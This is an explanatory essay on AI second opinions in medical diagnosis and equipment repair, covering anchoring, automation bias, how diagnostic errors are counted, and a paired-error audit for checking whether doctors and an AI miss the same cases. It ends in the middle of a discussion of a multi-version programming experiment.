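# AI second opinions in medical diagnosis and equipment repair: when they correct errors, when they add them, and who should defer to whom

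## What an AI second opinion is and how a diagnostic team can fail

A second opinion is a diagnosis of the same case by another person or system, used to check the first one. Doctors ask colleagues for one before major surgery, and mechanics ask someone more experienced when a fault won't go away. An AI system can now also give a second opinion. It takes in a scan, sensor readings or a written description of the case and returns one or more likely causes.

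Hospitals have good reason to want an AI second opinion. Diagnostic error kills or permanently disables an estimated 795,000 people a year in the United States, according to earlier research cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). Amoei and colleagues argue that an extra automated check can also add errors, although health systems often assume it can only reduce them. The check corrects an error only if the AI is right, the person is wrong, and the person switches to the AI's answer. It adds an error if the person gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

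### Diagnosis as a loop

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician gathers findings from the patient's history, an examination and tests, interprets them, and forms a working diagnosis, which is usually a list of candidate causes. The next test narrows or reorders the list. The clinician continues until further testing is no longer worthwhile, and treatment can then begin even though the diagnosis is well short of certain. The patient's response to treatment becomes a new finding.

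Repair follows the same cycle. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs the machines in its data centers. A monitoring system takes a suspect machine offline, and stress tests run for many hours. If the machine fails, an AI system picks the likely faulty part from more than 100 replaceable ones, a technician makes the prescribed repair, and the tests run again. If the machine still fails after a set number of rounds, the case goes to expert technicians.

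People working alone may be weakest at listing possible causes. Hu and Ash (2026), in *Chat Debugging*, cite earlier research in which programmers seldom came up with more than a few hypotheses per bug, and fixed bugs faster and more often when someone gave them a list of hypotheses. Nobody tests for a cause that isn't on the list, so this is an obvious place for a second opinion to help.

### Two cases

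A hypothetical 72-year-old man with congestive heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can back up into the lungs, arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Before any doctor sees him, a triage nurse records the reason for the visit as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). He actually has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals by breathless patients with heart failure, some of whom had a clot.

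The doctor finds swollen neck veins, which fit both heart failure and a clot. *Pulmonary Embolism Management Audit and Machine Learning Analysis of Delayed Anticoagulation* reports that clot patients with this sign at a Swiss hospital started blood thinners later, perhaps because doctors were considering other diagnoses. The doctor thinks heart failure is most likely and orders BNP, a blood test for worsening heart failure. The result is high, which is unsurprising in a man who has had the disease for years. He gets drugs to clear the fluid and feels somewhat better. Nobody has ordered a test that could point to a clot, such as a D-dimer blood test, a CT scan with contrast or an ultrasound of the legs. His improvement seems to confirm the diagnosis, but the National Academies warn that getting better after a treatment doesn't prove the diagnosis was right.

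The doctor may have been *anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first diagnosis one forms or is shown, despite later evidence. AI models also do this. Ly and colleagues found a pattern consistent with anchoring among doctors, who tested less often for clots when the nurse's entry mentioned heart failure, although those patients turned out to have clots about as often as the others.

A pickup truck can intermittently get stuck in second gear because a metal terminal has slipped back inside the connector plugged into its transmission control module, the electronic unit that runs the gearbox. The truck's computer keeps storing the fault code U0101, "Lost Communication With Transmission Control Module", so a dead circuit board in the module is the natural guess. GM (2015) lists the slipped terminal as a cause in a service bulletin, along with a connector lock not pushed all the way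 in, and instructs technicians not to replace any module until they have isolated the cause.

If the technician replaces the module anyway, unplugging the connector and plugging it back in may restore the contact for a while. The code clears, the technician blames the old board, and two weeks later the code returns. Several codes at once can be just as misleading. Jeep's *Transfer Case Shift Motor Wire Harness Connector Not Secured* (2023) lists six codes for parts as different as the thermostat heater, the oil pressure control and two gearbox solenoids. The cause is one loose ground cable, and the fix is to tighten a bolt, for which Jeep allows 0.4 hours of labor.

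### What counts as a second opinion

An AI system could be consulted at several points in either case, but it gives a second opinion only at some of them. If the doctor reads the AI's list of causes before forming a view, the AI has given a *first opinion*, which the doctor then checks. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) distinguishes a serial workflow, in which doctors reach their own diagnosis and then review the AI's suggestions, from a concurrent one, in which the AI contributes while they are still reasoning. The AI gives a second opinion only in the serial workflow, because the doctor has already made a diagnosis that it can be checked against.

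*Triage* sorts cases by urgency without identifying their cause. Urgency and cause can be unrelated. In the emergency department described in *Implementation of Revised Simplified Geneva Score in Triage Nurse Evaluation*, the five-level urgency system on its own did not rank patients with a lung clot any differently from those without one.

An *alert* is a signal that something is out of range. Google's monitoring system produces alerts, and the diagnosis comes only after hours of testing. Fault codes cause trouble because they look like diagnoses but are closer to alerts. The code U0101 means that messages from the module have stopped arriving, which could be due to a dead module or a bad connector. *Avoiding NFF* (2005), a report in the trade magazine Aviation Today, describes the same problem in aircraft, where mechanics remove a flight computer because it shows a fault that another unit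 has caused.

The AI systems are of roughly three kinds, which take different inputs. An image classifier takes a picture, such as a mammogram, and returns a label or a score. A failure predictor learns from past test and sensor data. Google's HardwareDx, for example, combines test results, temperatures and error logs with a map of how the machine's parts connect, and estimates the probability that each part is faulty. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can work from a case description in ordinary words, and many also accept photographs.

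The language model is the most flexible of these and the most dependent on what the user supplies, because it can't probe a circuit or examine a patient on its own. Hu and Ash collected 17 chat logs from engineering students who used 2025 chatbots to find faults in circuits during a timed exam. The chatbots often listed the true cause among their first suggestions, and almost all their factual errors came after a student shared a photograph. In one log, ChatGPT's reply gave a "99% confident" diagnosis that wires were connected to the wrong pins of a chip. The board was wired correctly, and the fault was in the settings of the oscilloscope, the instrument measuring it.

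### Four outcomes and a fifth event

Let a person and an AI diagnose the same case separately, and compare both answers with the truth. There are four possible results. Amoei and colleagues illustrate them with a hypothetical hospital that reviews 1,000 cases, and their percentages give these counts:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | both right: 845 | AI-only error: 60 |
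| **Human wrong** | human-only error: 80 | shared error: 15 |

The breathless man's case is a *human-only error* if the AI's diagnosis is a clot, and the AI could then correct the doctor. It is a *shared error* if the AI's diagnosis is also wrong. An *AI-only error* would involve a different patient, one whose heart failure really has worsened, where the doctor is right and the AI's diagnosis is a clot.

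Agreement between the doctor and the AI doesn't show that they are right, because they also agree when both attribute a clot's symptoms to the heart. Such a shared error is dangerous because nothing prompts another look, whereas different errors at least produce a visible disagreement. Shared errors matter most when the two sets of errors are *correlated*, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than the errors of two independent diagnosticians would (a hospital can measure this on its own cases). This can happen when the AI and the doctor both read the nurse's "SOB/CHF". A doctor who then takes the AI's answer as independent confirmation shows *correlation neglect*, which means treating two opinions as separate evidence when they rest partly on the same facts.

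In the hypothetical hospital, the doctors alone make 95 errors and the AI alone makes 75. If the doctors always adopted the AI's answer, they would correct 80 errors and add 60. If they always knew which answer to believe, they would make only the 15 errors they share with the AI. Real teams accept some of the AI's corrections and some of its errors. If the doctors accept half of the 80 corrections and a quarter of the 60 new errors, they end with 95 − 40 + 15 = 70 errors, fewer than either the doctors or the AI alone. This is called *complementarity*. If they accept half of the 60 new errors instead, they end with 85, which is better than the doctors alone but worse than the AI alone.

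The table records what each party does alone, so it doesn't show the subtracted 40 or the added 15 or 30. An *induced error* occurs when a person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing AI advice. The 60 AI-only errors are opportunities for induced errors, but how many actually happen depends on how the advice is presented and how the doctors interpret it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of language models as second-opinion givers, warns that a plausible second opinion may move a physician's decision in the wrong direction. The counts in the table can also change, because an AI that has read the doctor's diagnosis may give a different answer than it would have given alone.

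Induced errors are one result of *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A person with this bias may follow wrong advice or miss a problem the machine did not flag, as when a technician skips the connector because the diagnostic software lists only the board. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling. This distinction is useful to anyone checking for overreliance, because a doctor may say they distrust the software and still follow it when the waiting room is full.

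The opposite failure is *under-reliance*, rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. One of Hu and Ash's students had an amplifier that lacked the resistors needed to set its operating voltage. ChatGPT listed the missing resistors as the fourth of four possible causes and later said the connections appeared to be in order, but the student kept suspecting the connections until the 30 minutes ran out. *RareLens* (2026), a study of AI help with rare diseases, suggests that doctors may not revise their diagnoses because they are reluctant to take a machine's advice over their own judgment, or because they anchor on their initial hypothesis. The student had asked for the advice, so the student's log fits anchoring at least as well as distrust.

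### Where medicine and repair differ

The four outcomes apply equally to a hospital and a workshop, but the consequences of a disagreement and the ways to settle it are harder to generalize from one to the other.

Doctors often learn the correct diagnosis late. van Maanen, Trinks-Roerdink and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic delay in pulmonary embolism*, pooled 12 studies and found that diagnosis came an average of 6.3 days after the first symptoms. In the veterans' hospitals, doctors diagnosed a clot during 0.23% of the emergency visits and within 30 days of 1.1% of them. If those clots were present from the start, as Ly and colleagues assume, the emergency doctors missed most of them. Google's technicians learn within hours whether a machine passes its tests, but a pass shows only that the machine works. If a technician has reseated several parts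 at once (unplugged them and plugged them back in), nobody can be sure which one was at fault. Intermittent faults take longer to find. Aviation Today's *Finding No Fault* (2010) reports that a cracked solder joint may show up in a first test but be undetectable by the time the unit reaches the repair depot. It also reports that some types of aircraft unit passed the depot's tests more than half the time.

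Another test can harm a patient. A biopsy can injure or kill, and a false positive can lead to a series of further tests and treatments. The National Academies recount the case of a 90-year-old lawyer with a spot on the lung, whose doctors judged a biopsy so risky and cancer so likely that they were comfortable giving radiation without one. Another test on a machine mainly takes time, but the delay can matter because when one machine fails in a large AI training run, thousands of others may stand idle.

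Mistakes in medicine and equipment repair also harm different people. The patient bears the consequences of a doctor's mistake, while a wrong repair usually costs the owner money and makes the technician somewhat less credible, unless someone's life depends on the machine. A conference paper on aircraft maintenance (Baker, 2019) describes an aircraft that crashed after 23 rounds of "no fault found" and a reset.

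Finally, a technician can often undo a wrong action. Google's plan for a suspected processor starts with the cheapest and most reversible step, which is to reseat it, then swaps the processor, and then swaps the motherboard. There are exceptions, such as swapping a high-voltage part with the power still on. Whether an action can be undone affects the choice of a *deference rule*, a rule set in advance for whose diagnosis stands, or what happens next, when the human and the AI disagree. If the technician suspects the connector and the AI suggests the board, the rule can be to reseat the connector and retest before deciding who is right. For the breathless man, both waiting and treating are risky, because an untreated clot can kill him and a blood thinner can cause bleeding that stopping the drug won't reverse. The National Academies hold that the benefit of promptly treating a clot in the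 lung can greatly exceed the harm of treating unnecessarily, so even a modest suspicion justifies a test, whether it comes from the doctor or from the AI.

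## Find where first diagnoses go wrong

Before buying an AI second opinion, a hospital or repair firm should find out which of its first diagnoses go wrong, how often, and at which step. This is hard because a wrong diagnosis looks the same in the record as a right one. The doctor who wrongly blames the breathless man's heart writes "heart failure" in his chart, and nothing marks the entry as an error unless someone later finds the clot.

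### How researchers count errors

Researchers have four main ways to find wrong diagnoses after the fact, and each leaves some patients out.

| Method | What researchers do | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Autopsy | Compare the cause of death with the diagnosis made in life | Everyone who survived, and most people who died, because hospitals now do few autopsies |
| Malpractice claims | Sort lawsuits by what went wrong | Errors nobody sued over; missed cancers are overrepresented |
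| Chart review | Read old records and judge whether the doctor could have made the diagnosis sooner | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Look-back | Count dangerous diseases that appear soon after a visit for a related symptom | Patients who recovered untreated or went elsewhere |

Chart review is the usual standard, but doctors who read the same chart often disagree about whether it contains an error. In *Electronic health record-based surveillance of diagnostic errors in primary care*, Singh, Giardina and colleagues gave each chart to two reviewers. Their agreement was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

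Charts are also incomplete. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) describes a study that sent people posing as patients to general medicine clinics. The charts from those visits showed only 5% of the costs of inappropriate tests and treatments. At two hospitals, researchers who followed emergency patients over time and phoned them found 18 times as much diagnostic harm as researchers who reviewed charts afterwards.

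The look-back method avoids arguments over individual charts. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 dizzy people home, and over the next month more of them have strokes than similar people normally would. The extra strokes are probably ones that doctors missed at the first visit, although nobody can tell which patients were misdiagnosed. Newman-Toker recommends this method for public reporting.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In studies of cancer, it can exceed 50% if researchers count short delays as errors, and fall below 10% if they count only long ones.

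### The main estimates

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans each year. They took 15 dangerous diseases and estimated how many Americans get each one in a year. They then multiplied that number by the share of cases that doctors miss and, separately, by the share that end in serious harm as a result. For stroke, 952,000 cases at a 17.5% miss rate gives about 166,000 missed strokes. Applying the 9.8% harm rate to all 952,000 cases gives about 94,000 people dead or disabled. With an allowance for other vascular diseases, infections and cancers, the total harmed came to 603,000. They divided this by 0.758 to get 795,000, because earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of serious harm to those three groups.

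The harm rate is the weakest input. Most studies of missed diseases don't record what happened to the patients afterwards, so the team pooled five other studies, in which 374 of 1,216 errors (30.8%) led to death or permanent disability, and scaled that one percentage for each disease. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023) examined the five studies. Two were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably recall the more harmful ones. One relied on voluntary incident reports, which probably understate harm. The other two used warning signs to pick charts for review, which favors patients who were harmed. In one of those two, *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013), the reviewers rated each error's potential rather than actual harm.

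Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues also doubt that a missed secondary diagnosis does as much harm as a missed principal one. Newman-Toker and colleagues got 549,000 when they counted only principal diagnoses, and their critics think this is probably closer to the truth. It seems safer to quote, preferably with "contributed to" instead of "caused". Both figures cover only diseases that doctors missed or found late, so they leave out harm from needless tests and from treating a disease the patient didn't have. An AI that suggests more diagnoses could cause more of both kinds of harm.

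A federal review of emergency departments, led by Newman-Toker, drew sharper objections. The review's headline figure was 7.4 million misdiagnoses a year, according to Pines (2022), one of its peer reviewers, in the response *The AHRQ Diagnostic Errors Study*. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the review extrapolated its overall estimates from four small studies outside the United States. Critics quoted in Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* object that the review based its harm rate on a single death in Canada.

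*The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) estimates that 5.08% of US adults, about 12 million people, experience an outpatient diagnostic error each year. Nearly all of that estimate comes from one year of primary care visits in two health systems. A computer search flagged visits that led to an unplanned hospital stay or another unscheduled visit within 14 days, and doctors reviewed samples of flagged and unflagged charts. They found 13 errors in 614 unflagged charts. Because there were 193,810 unflagged visits, those 13 errors account for 80% of the primary care estimate, and each one represents roughly 740,000 adults in the national figure. The researchers think the true rate could be well over 5%, because reviewers can't find errors that left no trace in the chart. They may be right, but a few more or fewer errors in the unflagged sample would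 have changed the national estimate by millions.

Andrew Auerbach and colleagues had pairs of clinicians review the records of 2,428 patients who died or went to intensive care at 29 US academic hospitals in 2019. The reviewers found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of the patients and judged that a diagnostic error had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. These patients had all become very ill, so the 23% doesn't apply to hospital patients in general.

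Dalal and colleagues came closer to an overall rate in a study at one Boston hospital. They reviewed 675 general medicine cases, deliberately including many high-risk ones, then reweighted the results to represent all 9,147 eligible cases. About 7.2% had a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% a severely harmful one. Newman-Toker extrapolates this to 376,000 severely harmed hospital patients a year nationwide, but concedes that people admitted for planned surgery may have a much lower risk.

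The breakdown by disease is more useful to a hospital choosing an AI than any of these totals. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks, 20.4% of clots in the veins and lungs and 62.1% of spinal abscesses. An AI that is excellent at recognizing heart attacks would have few errors to correct. Five conditions (stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, venous clots and lung cancer) account for 38.7% of the serious harm.

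### Anchoring in the emergency department

Most evidence on why doctors misdiagnose patients comes from written test cases or small experiments. Ly and colleagues' study of heart failure patients with shortness of breath instead used records from 104 veterans' hospitals from 2011 to 2018. The triage nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of the visits, or about 4,400.

The researchers adjusted for age, heart rate, oxygen level, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, the severity of the heart failure and several other things. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so that a doctor who rarely tests anyone couldn't produce the result. After adjustment, the two groups looked like this:

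| | Entry mentions heart failure | Entry doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Had a test that could point to a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had the BNP test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosis in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosis within 30 days, including the emergency visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The argument for anchoring depends on the last row. If nurses mentioned heart failure mainly when a clot was unlikely, doctors would be right to test those patients less, and fewer of them would have clots. Ly and colleagues found no such difference in clot rates. The doctors seem to have treated the mention of heart failure as evidence against a clot when it wasn't.

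The study can't prove this, because nobody assigned the wording at random. Patients whose entry mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots, and the researchers could adjust only for what the database held, which didn't include coughing up blood or swelling in both legs, for example. The patient may also have told both the nurse and the doctor that it was his heart again, in which case changing the nurse's entry would achieve nothing. JournalFeed, a service that summarizes emergency medicine research, adds that doctors order some of the counted tests for reasons other than a suspected clot.

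The last row is also less precise than it looks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.23 percentage points fewer clots to 0.36 more, so the true rate of clots could be about a fifth lower when the entry mentioned heart failure. Some of the clots found within 30 days may also have formed after the first visit. The researchers don't know whether the delays harmed anyone.

Even if anchoring on the nurse's entry explains the whole difference in emergency diagnoses, the effect is small. A gap of 0.15 percentage points over 4,400 visits is about seven clots in eight years, compared with around 940 that emergency doctors missed in total, if every clot found within 30 days was there from the start. Ly and colleagues say that anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes. Doctors may also anchor on a history of heart failure when the nurse doesn't mention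 it, but this design can't detect that because every patient had the history.

As an inexpensive remedy, they suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis. JournalFeed counters that the problem is how doctors respond to the information, not that triage provides it. A hospital could test this for itself by changing the form in some weeks and not in others.

### Errors of gathering, reasoning and follow-up

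To reduce missed clots, a hospital needs to know at which step doctors miss them. A workable test is to ask where the decisive finding was when the first diagnosis went wrong. If nobody had collected it, the error was in *gathering*. If the doctor had it and drew the wrong conclusion, the error was in *reasoning*. If a result came back and nobody acted on it, or nobody checked whether the treatment had worked, the error was in *follow-up*.

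Many errors are of more than one kind. Not testing the breathless man for a clot was a failure of gathering, but the doctor didn't order the test because heart failure already seemed to explain everything. Singh and colleagues sorted 190 primary care errors by where the process broke down, using five categories that only partly match these three, and found that 43.7% involved more than one category. Problems were most common in the visit itself, at 78.9%. The reviewers found problems with taking the history in 56.3% of all cases, with the physical examination in 47.4%, and with ordering further tests in 57.4%. Problems with tracking and following up results appeared in 14.7%. In 81.1% of the cases the doctor had written down no list of alternative diagnoses, although some may have considered alternatives without recording them.

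The hospital studies had similar results. Auerbach and colleagues estimated that fixing problems in assessing patients, or in choosing and interpreting tests, would reduce errors the most. The Boston study also linked harmful errors mainly to how doctors framed the case and which tests they ordered.

An AI is most likely to correct errors of reasoning, because the record already contains everything it needs. When the error is in gathering information, an AI reading the same incomplete note can't supply the missing finding and may well make the same mistake as the doctor. But it can ask for the finding. If a note describes a breathless man with swollen neck veins and a high BNP, the AI could ask whether anyone has tested for a clot, though this helps only if someone then does the test.

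Preventing follow-up errors may not require a second opinion. Singh and colleagues based their outpatient estimate partly on a set of 587 lung cancer cases. In 127 of these cases (22%), doctors had failed to act within seven days on a warning sign such as an abnormal chest X-ray. A clerk could catch many of these errors by checking a daily list of abnormal X-rays that no one had acted on.

Chart review probably makes AI look more useful than it is. The reviewers in the primary care study counted an error only if the available information pointed to the right diagnosis or should have prompted more tests. If the doctor never asked about a symptom and so never wrote it down, the reviewers could easily miss the error. The errors that chart reviewers find therefore tend to be ones that an AI reading the same chart could also find.

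### What an AI has to beat

An AI should have to do better than the other available remedies, not just doing nothing. The evidence for most of those remedies is limited. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues note that few high-quality studies exist, most tested a remedy at only one site, and many were small.

The remedy with the best record targets a single disease. Newman-Toker credits new tests, standard protocols for chest pain, and quality measures backed by money and regulation with cutting the miss rate for heart attacks to 1–2%. A hospital whose errors cluster in one or two diseases should probably try remedies specific to those diseases before anything more general.

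In *structured reflection*, doctors go back over a case and list the findings for and against each possible cause. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues tested it in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (2010). They showed 36 trainee doctors some cases with the diagnoses attached, then asked for quick diagnoses of new cases, some of which resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. The second-year trainees did worse on the look-alikes, and reflection improved their diagnoses. Reflection requires only time, but the written cases supplied every finding, so the experiment did not test errors in gathering information.

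Training in *cognitive forcing* teaches people to notice their own biases and to stop and consider alternatives. Sherbino and colleagues (2014) found no benefit in a controlled trial with medical students, which Amoei and colleagues cite as a reason for interest in AI checks. This finding is compatible with the result of the reflection experiment, which instructed trainees to reflect on the case in front of them, while the medical students had to remember a lesson and recognize when to use it. If that difference explains the results, a prompt at the right moment will help more than a course, and a paper form could provide that prompt as easily as an AI.

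A second human opinion often changes the diagnosis. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after referral to general internists at the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis was the same for 36 patients, more precise for 188, and distinctly different for 62, or about one in five. Doctors refer the cases that puzzle them, so this figure can't be taken as their error rate across all patients. The study also treats Mayo's diagnosis as the correct one. The Mayo doctors could examine the patients and order tests, which let them fix errors in how information had been gathered. An AI that only reads the referral letter gives a much narrower kind of second opinion.

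Diagnostic software predates language models by decades. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and colleagues asked 216 medical students, trainee doctors and senior doctors to diagnose difficult written cases, first alone and then with one of two programs, ILIAD or QMR. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using the program and 45.4% afterwards, and students gained the most. Users had to choose which findings to enter, so the program could work only with what they had thought important. Language models remove much of that work, so trials of them should have to show a gain clearly larger than six percentage points on hard cases.

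### A procedure for listing local errors

A clinic can't tell from national figures which errors it makes. In Singh and colleagues' study of two health systems, acute kidney failure came first on the list of errors among the older veterans, while pneumonia came first in the private system. *Site Level Analysis of Diagnostic Process Failures* likewise reports that hospitals in one network may have different weak points. A clinic or repair firm can draw up its own list as follows.

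1. Pull the cases that came back. For a clinic, start with visits that led to an unplanned hospital stay between 24 hours and 14 days later. Singh and colleagues found errors in 21% of these, against 5% of visits that led only to another unscheduled visit. When they had tried three or four weeks, the link to the first visit was less clear. A repair firm can pull machines that return with the same complaint within a set number of weeks or operating hours, along with replaced parts that later passed a bench test.

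2. Add a random sample of cases that didn't come back, and phone some of those patients or customers. Some will have gone elsewhere.

3. Have two people review each case separately, and a third settle disagreements. None of them should have handled the case. They should judge only what the first doctor or technician knew or could easily have found out, and they should leave the amount of harm aside, because knowing that a case ended badly makes the error look more obvious.

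4. For each error, write down the original complaint, the first diagnosis, the final diagnosis, the finding that would have changed the answer, and whether the failure was in gathering, reasoning or follow-up. Hospitals that want more detail can use the scheme in *Analyzing diagnostic errors in the acute setting*, which has 41 possible failure points.

5. Group the errors by complaint and first diagnosis, such as "breathless, called heart failure" or "code U0101, replaced the module". Grouping by the missed disease alone spreads them too thinly: the 190 primary care errors involved 68 different diagnoses, and the commonest made up less than 7%. A small clinic may need several years of records. The private system had nearly 50,000 patients but only 220 usable returns to hospital in a year, which at a 21% yield means about 46 errors.

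6. Tell whoever made the first diagnosis. In the primary care study, a different practitioner saw the patient on the return visit in 85.8% of cases, so the first one may never have learned of the mistake.

7. Send follow-up errors to whoever runs the reminder system. Keep the rest as test cases for an AI, along with a sample of cases that people got right, and give the AI only what was in the record at the time of the first diagnosis.

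## Measure whether the human and the AI miss the same cases

A clinic that has listed its own errors can't tell from the vendor's accuracy figure whether an AI would get those cases right. Amoei and colleagues point out that two AI models can both be 90% accurate even though one fails on exactly the cases the doctors get wrong and the other gets those cases right. To find out, the clinic has to give the same cases to its doctors and to the AI, and compare the answers case by case.

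### The paired audit

In October 2026 Amoei and colleagues proposed measuring this with what they call a paired-error audit. As far as they know, nobody has published such a comparison for unaided doctors and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases, so the procedure is untested. It works as follows.

1. Record the doctor's diagnosis and treatment plan before the doctor sees any output from the AI.
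2. Run the AI on the same information, and keep its version and instructions fixed for the whole audit.
3. Score both diagnoses against a reference standard, which the hospital must choose in advance.
4. Put each case in one of the four cells (both right, human-only error, AI-only error, shared error), and count the cells separately for each type of case.

Small choices at each step can change which cell a case falls in. It is hard to give the doctor and the AI the same information, because the doctor met the patient and the AI only reads the record. A finished note also contains the doctor's diagnosis, which the AI may repeat. The hospital should therefore remove the doctor's assessment, and everything added after it, before giving the note to the AI.

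Language models can also answer the same case differently on different runs. Amoei and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy changed when researchers reordered the same clinical facts. The hospital should decide beforehand which run counts, or run each case several times and report how often the answer changes.

The same rule for scoring lists should apply to the doctor and the AI. If the doctor writes down one diagnosis and the AI lists five, the AI has five chances to be right. For a second opinion, it may be enough for the correct diagnosis to appear anywhere on the list, since the doctor can then test for it.

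The hardest part is finding a good reference standard. Suppose two reviewers read the breathless man's chart and also conclude that he has heart failure. The audit then records the error shared by the doctor and the AI as "both right", so audits probably undercount shared errors more than any other kind. A later finding, such as a clot on a scan two weeks afterwards, is a better standard than a panel rereading the same chart.

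### Reading the four cells

In the 1,000 hypothetical cases from the first section, the doctors are wrong in 9.5%, the AI in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven. The audit's count is 15, or 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues conclude that the hospital can't assume the errors are independent. They suggest setting a no-go limit in advance, for example at 1.2 times the independent rate, which this pair would exceed.

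A hospital that rejected the AI for this reason might lose a useful check. The AI is right on 80 of the doctors' 95 errors, or 84%, a figure that Amoei and colleagues don't give. If the AI were equally accurate but its errors were independent of the doctors', it would be right on about 88, so the overlap reduces the possible corrections from about 88 to 80 per 1,000 cases.

The ratio also depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose a doctor and an AI are each wrong in 1% of cases and share a tenth of their errors. Their ratio is 10, because they are both wrong ten times as often as independence predicts, yet the AI is right on 90% of the doctor's errors. If two diagnosticians are each wrong half the time and make exactly the same errors, their ratio is only 2, even though neither can correct the other.

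Amoei and colleagues also ask for a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The hypothetical hospital's coefficient is about 0.10, which sounds much milder than "2.1 times". It seems best to report all of these but base the decision on two simpler rates, how often the AI is right when the doctor is wrong (84%) and how often it is wrong when the doctor is right (60 of 905 cases, or 6.6%).

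Overlap matters more for deciding how far to trust agreement. If all 15 shared errors are cases where the doctor and the AI give the same wrong answer, they agree on 860 cases and are wrong in 1.7% of them. If their errors were independent, that rate would be 0.8%. Both rates are far below the doctors' error rate of 9.5%, so agreement is still reassuring, but less so than it would seem if we assumed independence.

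In some of the 15 shared errors, the doctor and the AI may have given different wrong answers. Two wrong answers always match in a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a slide shows cancer, but they can differ in open diagnosis. If a patient has a clot, and the doctor diagnoses heart failure while the AI diagnoses pneumonia, both are wrong, but their disagreement may lead to a scan that shows the clot. The four cells don't separate such cases from those where both diagnose heart failure. A hospital should also record whether the two wrong answers match, which takes one extra column in the spreadsheet.

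### How many cases the audit needs

Amoei and colleagues warn that an audit can easily be too small. Under their rule, a human-AI pair passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for shared errors lies below the limit. If the limit is 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, a pair tested on 1,000 cases can share at most two errors and still pass. A pair whose errors are independent will share about seven, so it passes only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, it passes 60% of the time.

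Few hospitals can have experts settle the true diagnosis in 20,000 cases, so in practice the rule would reject almost every AI, including those with independent errors. This looks like a problem with the rule.

The same 1,000 cases are enough to estimate usefully how often the AI is right when the human is wrong, which is the more practical question. If the AI is right on 80 of 95 human errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 90%. Even a clinic with only 46 known errors, like the private system in the earlier primary care study, could make a rougher estimate. If the AI were right on 39 of them, the interval would run from 72% to 92%.

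Such a clinic can avoid auditing every visit by running the AI on all its known errors and on a few hundred random cases that the doctors got right, then weighting the two groups by how common they are. At the hypothetical hospital's rates, 300 of these random cases would include about 20 AI-only errors. If the known errors come from chart review, the result will probably make the AI look somewhat better than it is.

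Serious harm is harder to measure. If it occurs in about 1% of cases, 1,000 cases will contain about ten examples. Amoei and colleagues call this sample the minimum for detecting such events and too small for a precise estimate. They want a separate, stricter limit on shared errors in cases where a mistake could do serious harm. That seems right, though ten examples can reveal only a large problem.

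### Why errors fall on the same cases

Errors can coincide just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and 100 are hard. A doctor and an AI each get 2% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones wrong, and within each group their errors are independent. Each makes 68 errors, and they share about 25 of them. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 cases, they would share fewer than five. This is one reason to count the cells separately for each type of case. Amoei and colleagues cite a real example from breast screening, where growths that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

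Some software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. The benefit depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defense program without discussing it with one another, and the researchers ran every version on a million random inputs.

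Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. The published statistics imply that there would have been about 126 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

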